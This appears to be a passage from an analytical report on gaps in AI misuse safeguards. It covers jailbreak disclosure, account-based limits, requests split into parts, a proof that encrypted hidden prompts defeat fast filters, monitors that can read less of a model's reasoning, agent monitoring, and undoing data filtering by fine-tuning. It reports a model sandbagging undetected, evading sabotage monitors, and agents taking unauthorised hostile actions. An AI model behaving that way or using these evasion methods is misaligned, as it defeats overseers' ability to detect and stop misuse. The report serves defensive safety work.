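In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports, grade them on a common scale, tell every affected company at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before researchers could publish. It would also pay researchers with money from the developers and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each fix took. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that center.

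Companies have some reasons to resist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. Leaving an emailed report unanswered may therefore be safer for the company, though worse for everyone else. Developers also grade the reports they receive, and each serious finding makes it harder for them to boast about security. Publishing repair times would help correct this, because a company that was slow to make repairs would look worse than one that had only received a lot of reports.

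The comparison with software is imperfect. A software patch often removes a flaw completely, so researchers can explain the flaw in detail once people have installed the fix. A retrained classifier may block 99% of attempts but miss a slightly different variant, so publishing the details could show attackers where to look. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models, which criminals and foreign governments would badly want to steal. Both problems are reasons to publish only outlines and statistics, but they don't justify a developer ignoring the reports it receives.

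## Gaps that would need new methods

Even the best-defended models have weaknesses that a better reporting system won't fix. Published defences do poorly against attackers who use many accounts, requests that look harmful only in combination, and agents that act on other people's systems. They also depend on models writing out their reasoning, which the newest model does less reliably, and most of these defences can't protect an open-weight model. Building better account systems is mostly an engineering problem, but readable reasoning and safe open-weight models need research that nobody has finished.

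### Attackers who return with new accounts

An adaptive attacker fails many times before succeeding. The developer could use those failures to detect the attack, but a classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't link them.

OpenAI has started to measure how well a model resists repeated jailbreak attempts. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of an attacker's n attempts. OpenAI found that Astra did better than its earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. The test covered the main model without its outer layers.

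Account limits can make the same robustness go further. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the developer bans an account after b blocked attempts, and a new account costs a dollars. On average, the attacker needs 1/p attempts, so:

expected cost of accounts = a / (p × b)

If Heron, the imaginary hosted model, resists 99.9% of attempts and its developer bans accounts after 20 failures, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts and 50 accounts. The accounts cost $500 if a reseller charges $10 for each. They cost up to $25,000 if each requires the $500 deposit that Gleave suggests, provided the developer bans each one before the attacker has used much of the deposit. Real adaptive attackers learn from their failures and would need fewer attempts, but the effects of the two defences still multiply, so making the model ten times harder to break raises the cost tenfold at either price.

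Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he would also like accounts to build up a reputation, so that a model's restrictions are tight for a new customer, loosen after a record of legitimate use, and tighten again if the account makes many risky requests. Customers could use pseudonyms. Services that resell access, such as OpenRouter, would pass on a consistent identifier for each of their customers. Gleave considers this an engineering and business problem rather than a research problem, though he warns that the need to coordinate across an industry can delay even simple measures.

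OpenAI has deployed part of this. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview gives no figure for how much this slows an attacker.

Account reputation doesn't stop an attacker who buys an account with a good history. To stop that attacker, the developer has to recognise that several accounts are being used for the same attack. Each attempt in an adaptive search is usually a revision of an earlier one, so the developer could look for clusters of similar blocked requests. If it linked the accounts of Heron's attacker after the third ban, it could close the other 47 at once.

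Cross-account detection can also group innocent users together, since thirty students may paste in the same assignment, or an app may add the same instructions to every customer's message. It would also miss anything the attacker tried on another company's model. No developer seems to have published how often it catches attackers this way or how often it links innocent users by mistake, so outsiders can't tell how useful the method is.

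Limits on accounts will matter more as attackers automate. In February 2026 the UK's AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program can make thousands of attempts with little human effort, so account limits may soon slow attackers more than the labour of finding jailbreaks does.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

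Suppose someone planning to rob a jeweller asks Heron how a certain alarm works, when shops usually change shifts, and how police decide which calls to answer first. Plenty of innocent people ask each of these questions.

Say that one user in 100,000 is a robber, and that each question is five times as common among robbers as among everyone else. If the questions are independent of one another, then after k of them:

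odds that the user is a robber = starting odds × 5^k

The chance is about 1 in 20,000 after one question, 3% after five and 80% after eight. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could therefore step in at some point, but one that checks each message separately would never get beyond 1 in 20,000. A developer would face the same limit if a user asked each question from a different account.

However, the independence assumption often fails. A security consultant who asks one of these questions will probably ask all eight, so the full set may be hardly more suspicious than a single question. Reading the whole history helps detect a divided request, but it can't show whether a dual-use request is malicious if honest professionals have the same history. The developer then needs to know who the user is, which is the purpose of trusted access.

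OpenAI has a safeguard for part of this problem, called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reports that Astra improved significantly on all of them. That is encouraging, but unlike most people in distress, someone who has deliberately split up a weapons project is trying to fool the system.

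Gleave points out that breaking a project into small, unconnected questions also makes the model less useful to the attacker. If the attacker instead keeps the project in one long session, a question such as how to keep the fumes from attracting the police will eventually reveal the project's purpose.

### What the impossibility proof covers

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no fast filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof concerns disguised requests and does not cover requests split into parts.

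The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which one person can create quickly but everyone else needs a set amount of computing to solve. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for:

r^(2^t) mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square the number t times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows the primes can shrink the exponent first. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs about a billion.

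In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the encrypted text in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

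This depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.
- The filter is much faster than the model, and can't inspect the model's weights or architecture while screening prompts.
- The filter must accept ordinary prompts, which are highly varied.
- The model decodes and obeys messages hidden in this way.

The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way, but they don't show that Claude or GPT does. They accept that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw people had considered theoretical. That is a fair warning, though one example doesn't show how often such flaws matter. A milder version of the problem already exists, because a capable model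 can understand codes that a small monitor can't.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover much more powerful prompt filters, but those versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Tampering with the model could make this happen, but that isn't an ordinary jailbreak.

Their theorem on output filters applies even to a filter with more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can check whether an answer is harmful, because the harm appears only when someone acts on it. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. By contrast, a chemist can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent. The theorem therefore has little bearing on most of the answers that FAR.AI counted as jailbreaks.

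The prompt-filter theorem doesn't apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations. The model has to decrypt the hidden request before it can carry it out, so signs of the request may appear in those activations. A reasoning monitor is a less clear case, because the model might decrypt the request without writing it down. The proof doesn't rule out either defence, but that doesn't show that either would work.

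This distinction affects how a developer should build a two-stage system. If the low-compute first stage misses a disguised prompt, the high-compute second stage never checks it. A first stage that is a small external classifier has the weakness that the proof exploits. Anthropic's latest system uses a probe for the first stage instead.

An attacker who divides a harmful request across several messages causes a different problem. In the proof, one prompt contains the entire request, and a filter with enough computing time could find it. A filter that sees only one message at a time can't find a divided request, however powerful it is, because no single message contains it. The developer needs to give the filter more of the user's history.

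### Reasoning that is harder to read

The reasoning monitor that Gleave ranks first works best when the model writes down what it is about to do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra does this less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

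Part of the change, according to OpenAI, is that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company says it didn't intend (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding from the system card, that just telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

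Brevity probably doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, OpenAI found Astra significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". If Astra differed only in writing less, one would expect the two models to be similarly monitorable at equal lengths.

OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out its working to solve harder ones. For misuse, the effect would vary by domain. A model needs very little reasoning to recall a known procedure for making a toxin, but a lot to develop a new exploit over many steps. A reasoning monitor would then lose most of its value on simple requests for dangerous facts. An output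 classifier should do best on those requests, as long as the model doesn't disguise its answer.

In an invented example, 1,000 harmful requests get past Heron's refusal training, and a monitor that reads only the answers catches 800. A second monitor reads the reasoning and catches 80% of the remaining cases in which Heron spells out its plan. If Heron spells out its plan 95% of the time, 48 requests get past both monitors. If it does so only 60% of the time, 104 get past, even though neither monitor has changed.

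OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a good reason to worry less about a model misbehaving on its own, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, because someone who has jailbroken a model can give it the same instruction. OpenAI does say that Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than Sol.

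Gleave seems to have made his ranking before OpenAI released Astra. The ranking could be right even so, since his preferred monitor also reads the answer, and Astra may still reveal its plans most of the time. But a company that starts building such a monitor now can't assume its next model will reason as openly as its current one.

The available remedies are incomplete. Gleave's second choice, training a model to reason about whether to refuse, doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is candid. Probes don't depend on what the model writes, though disguised activations may fool them. OpenAI says its results show that auditing a model requires more than reading its reasoning, and it is still investigating. The UK's AISI published a report in May 2026 on how oversight could deteriorate, and has since looked for weak points in the monitors that frontier companies use internally by attacking them.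 A developer can at least measure monitorability before each release, as OpenAI did, and strengthen its other defences if it declines.

Some outside researchers are more alarmed than OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning is "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", meaning the July break-in.

### Agents and long sessions

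FAR.AI's July test scored models' written replies to users, without giving the models tools. An agent also runs commands, and a command that is lawful on one network can be a crime on another. A member of a hospital's IT staff and a ransomware gang could both ask Heron, in the same words, to check the hospital's computers for weak passwords, and Heron would take the same steps for each. Better text classification can't separate the two cases, because the difference is whether the hospital gave permission.

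When a user names a target, a developer could ask them to prove that they control it, for example by placing a code on its website. That would require engineering and some patience from customers, but no new methods. This check wouldn't cover an agent that chooses its own targets partway through a job.

Results so far are mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests to agents more safely than Sol did, but AISI has seen agents take unauthorised hostile actions, both in simulations and against real organisations.

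Long sessions are also difficult to defend. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers do most of their safety training on short conversations because long ones are expensive. A long session can then take a model into situations that its training didn't cover. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If there were only ten kinds of message, a three-message conversation could take 1,000 forms and a ten-message one 10 billion. Developers can train on only a sample of these, so an attacker can look for a history unlike any in the sample.

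Monitoring a long session also takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads only the newest step processes 200,000 tokens in all, while one that rereads the full record after every step processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million, which is 100 times as many. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier computations or by reviewing the full record less often. But the less compute monitoring uses, the more easily it misses a harmful project that the attacker has spread over many steps.

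OpenAI already monitors the full record of its internal Astra agents, including their reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. It has added a similar system for customers that covers every use of Astra with tools, even though this takes significant computing power. OpenAI built the customer system to catch misbehaviour by the model rather than by users. The two problems overlap, because an attack on a hospital looks much the same in the record whether the user requested it or the model did it unprompted. But OpenAI would still need to show how well the system catches misuse by users.

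Monitoring speed matters more for agents than for chats. A monitor that reviews a chat an hour later can still get a chemist's account banned before the next stage of the project, but an agent can copy a database in that hour. Gleave notes that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first noticed the break-in in July. Requiring a monitor to approve each risky action in advance would be safer, but it would slow down honest customers, who account for nearly all the traffic.

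### Models that anyone can download

People who download an open-weight model don't have to get past any outer layers of defence, and Gleave's team has jailbroken every frontier release within a few hours. Gleave thinks part of this is easy to fix, because open-weight developers could use the same refusal training as the makers of hosted models. That would help against jailbreak prompts, but not against users who change the model itself.

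The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. A user can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. Gleave says this takes some skill and hardware, and that his team usually needs at least a few weeks to connect a new open-weight model to its fine-tuning system. He expects these requirements to deter some people, but not capable attackers with resources.

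Open-weight models, which people can download, are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a closed model gains a dangerous cyber skill today, its safeguards may therefore limit access to that skill for about half a year, until an open-weight model offers something similar.

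#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Users can remove a model's outer safeguards and train away its refusals, so the most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers do this by filtering the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested the filtering of pretraining data on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which the team trained from scratch without texts on biological threats. Defences added after pretraining have usually failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. UK AISI, which took part in the study, describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such attacks than defences added later. However, the models could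 still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering can't protect against an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help applying them.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a broader filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This reduced the model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions by 33%. If guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, for example, the filtered model would score about 45%. The filtered model kept its useful abilities, but evidently also much of the harmful knowledge.

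Even if a defence lasts for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, an attacker can run that many steps for little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single modern AI chip, or around $50. That doesn't include the work of finding suitable texts, and some attackers wouldn't know how to fine-tune a model. Gleave had guessed that undoing a filter would probably take hundreds of billions of tokens, according to the podcast's automatic transcript. That is hundreds of times more than O'Brien's team used.

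#### The October 2026 test on protein models

In October 2026, AISI summarised new results on filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The results come from the study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, and concern protein language models, not chatbots. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release them as open-weight models.

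The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins in the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in models trained without them. For other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore removed much of the benefit of a larger model for viral proteins, while leaving the benefit for other proteins almost unchanged.

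The average combines very different results for different viruses. In the largest model, predictions became much worse for retroviruses but hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured prediction skill, not the ability to cause harm, and that their type of model is relatively poor at viral proteins even without a filter.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost under $80. The data was easy to get because most of it is public.

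Undoing the filter took more computing for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle at much greater sizes, but their results don't settle whether it would. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computing needed rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued to a trillion parameters, undoing the filter would cost about $20,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the computing needed rose about twelvefold for a fourfold increase in size. At that rate, the cost at a trillion parameters would be around a million dollars. Both estimates go far beyond the data, and a large chatbot may behave quite differently from a large protein model.

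Other researchers are more sceptical of data filtering, even before anyone fine-tunes the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that dangerous knowledge in biological models either came back with minimal effort or, in some cases, had never really been removed. Both groups advise against relying on filtering alone.

Filtering also suits some domains better than others. A protein model doesn't seem to need data on viruses to learn about other proteins, so a developer loses little by removing it. Code is much harder to filter, because writing an exploit takes largely the same knowledge as ordinary programming and security work. Filtering is therefore least promising for cyber, the domain where AISI measured open-weight models closing the gap.

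#### Other ways to make safeguards last

The more ambitious aim of tamper-resistant training is to tie a model's refusals so closely to its other abilities that anyone who trains the refusals away also ruins the model. Gleave is hopeful about this research, but the published results have been poor, and filtering has so far resisted tampering much better.

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. One training run then produces two models, and the developer can give trusted users the complete one. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to 5 billion parameters. It would suit biologists who need the full model on their own machines. But someone with the right data could presumably fine-tune the released version to restore the dangerous knowledge, as with a filtered model.

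Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the data. Their models predicted a virus family well only after training on that family's own proteins, so an attacker without the data would struggle to restore the ability. This could work for new and unpublished data, but it is too late for sequences that are already public.

Few developers have made strict filtering standard. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, but Gleave says most companies don't want to change pretraining, by far the most expensive stage of building a model, when it already works. Testing filtering has become less expensive. FAR.AI plans runs on near-copies of a small Nvidia model at about $100,000 each, and estimates that a 120-billion-parameter run would cost about $2 million. Gleave expects open-weight developers to adopt filtering first, because they have fewer alternatives.

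### Which gaps need research

| Gap | Best current remedy | Maturity | New research or engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attackers with many accounts | Deposits, account reputation and detection of linked accounts | Developers already ban accounts, but attackers evade bans cheaply. Deposits and shared identifiers are proposals, and cross-account detection has no published results. | Mostly engineering, plus cooperation between companies |
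| Divided and dual-use requests | Monitoring of whole conversations and account histories, with trusted access | OpenAI has tested a version on self-harm and violence. Results for weapons projects are lacking. | Engineering for requests divided within one account. Some dual-use requests will stay ambiguous whatever the method. |
| Less readable reasoning | Monitors that also use answers, actions and activations | Developers already use these monitors. Ways to audit a model without its written reasoning are still at the research stage. | New research |
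| Agents and long sessions | Monitoring of the full record, with people who can stop the agent | OpenAI has deployed this against misbehaving models, but hasn't shown how well it catches misuse. | Engineering for permissions and monitoring, research for safety training that holds up over long sessions |
| Open-weight models | Strict filtering of pretraining data | OpenAI has used it in one release. In tests on small models, fine-tuning could undo it for under $100. | New research |
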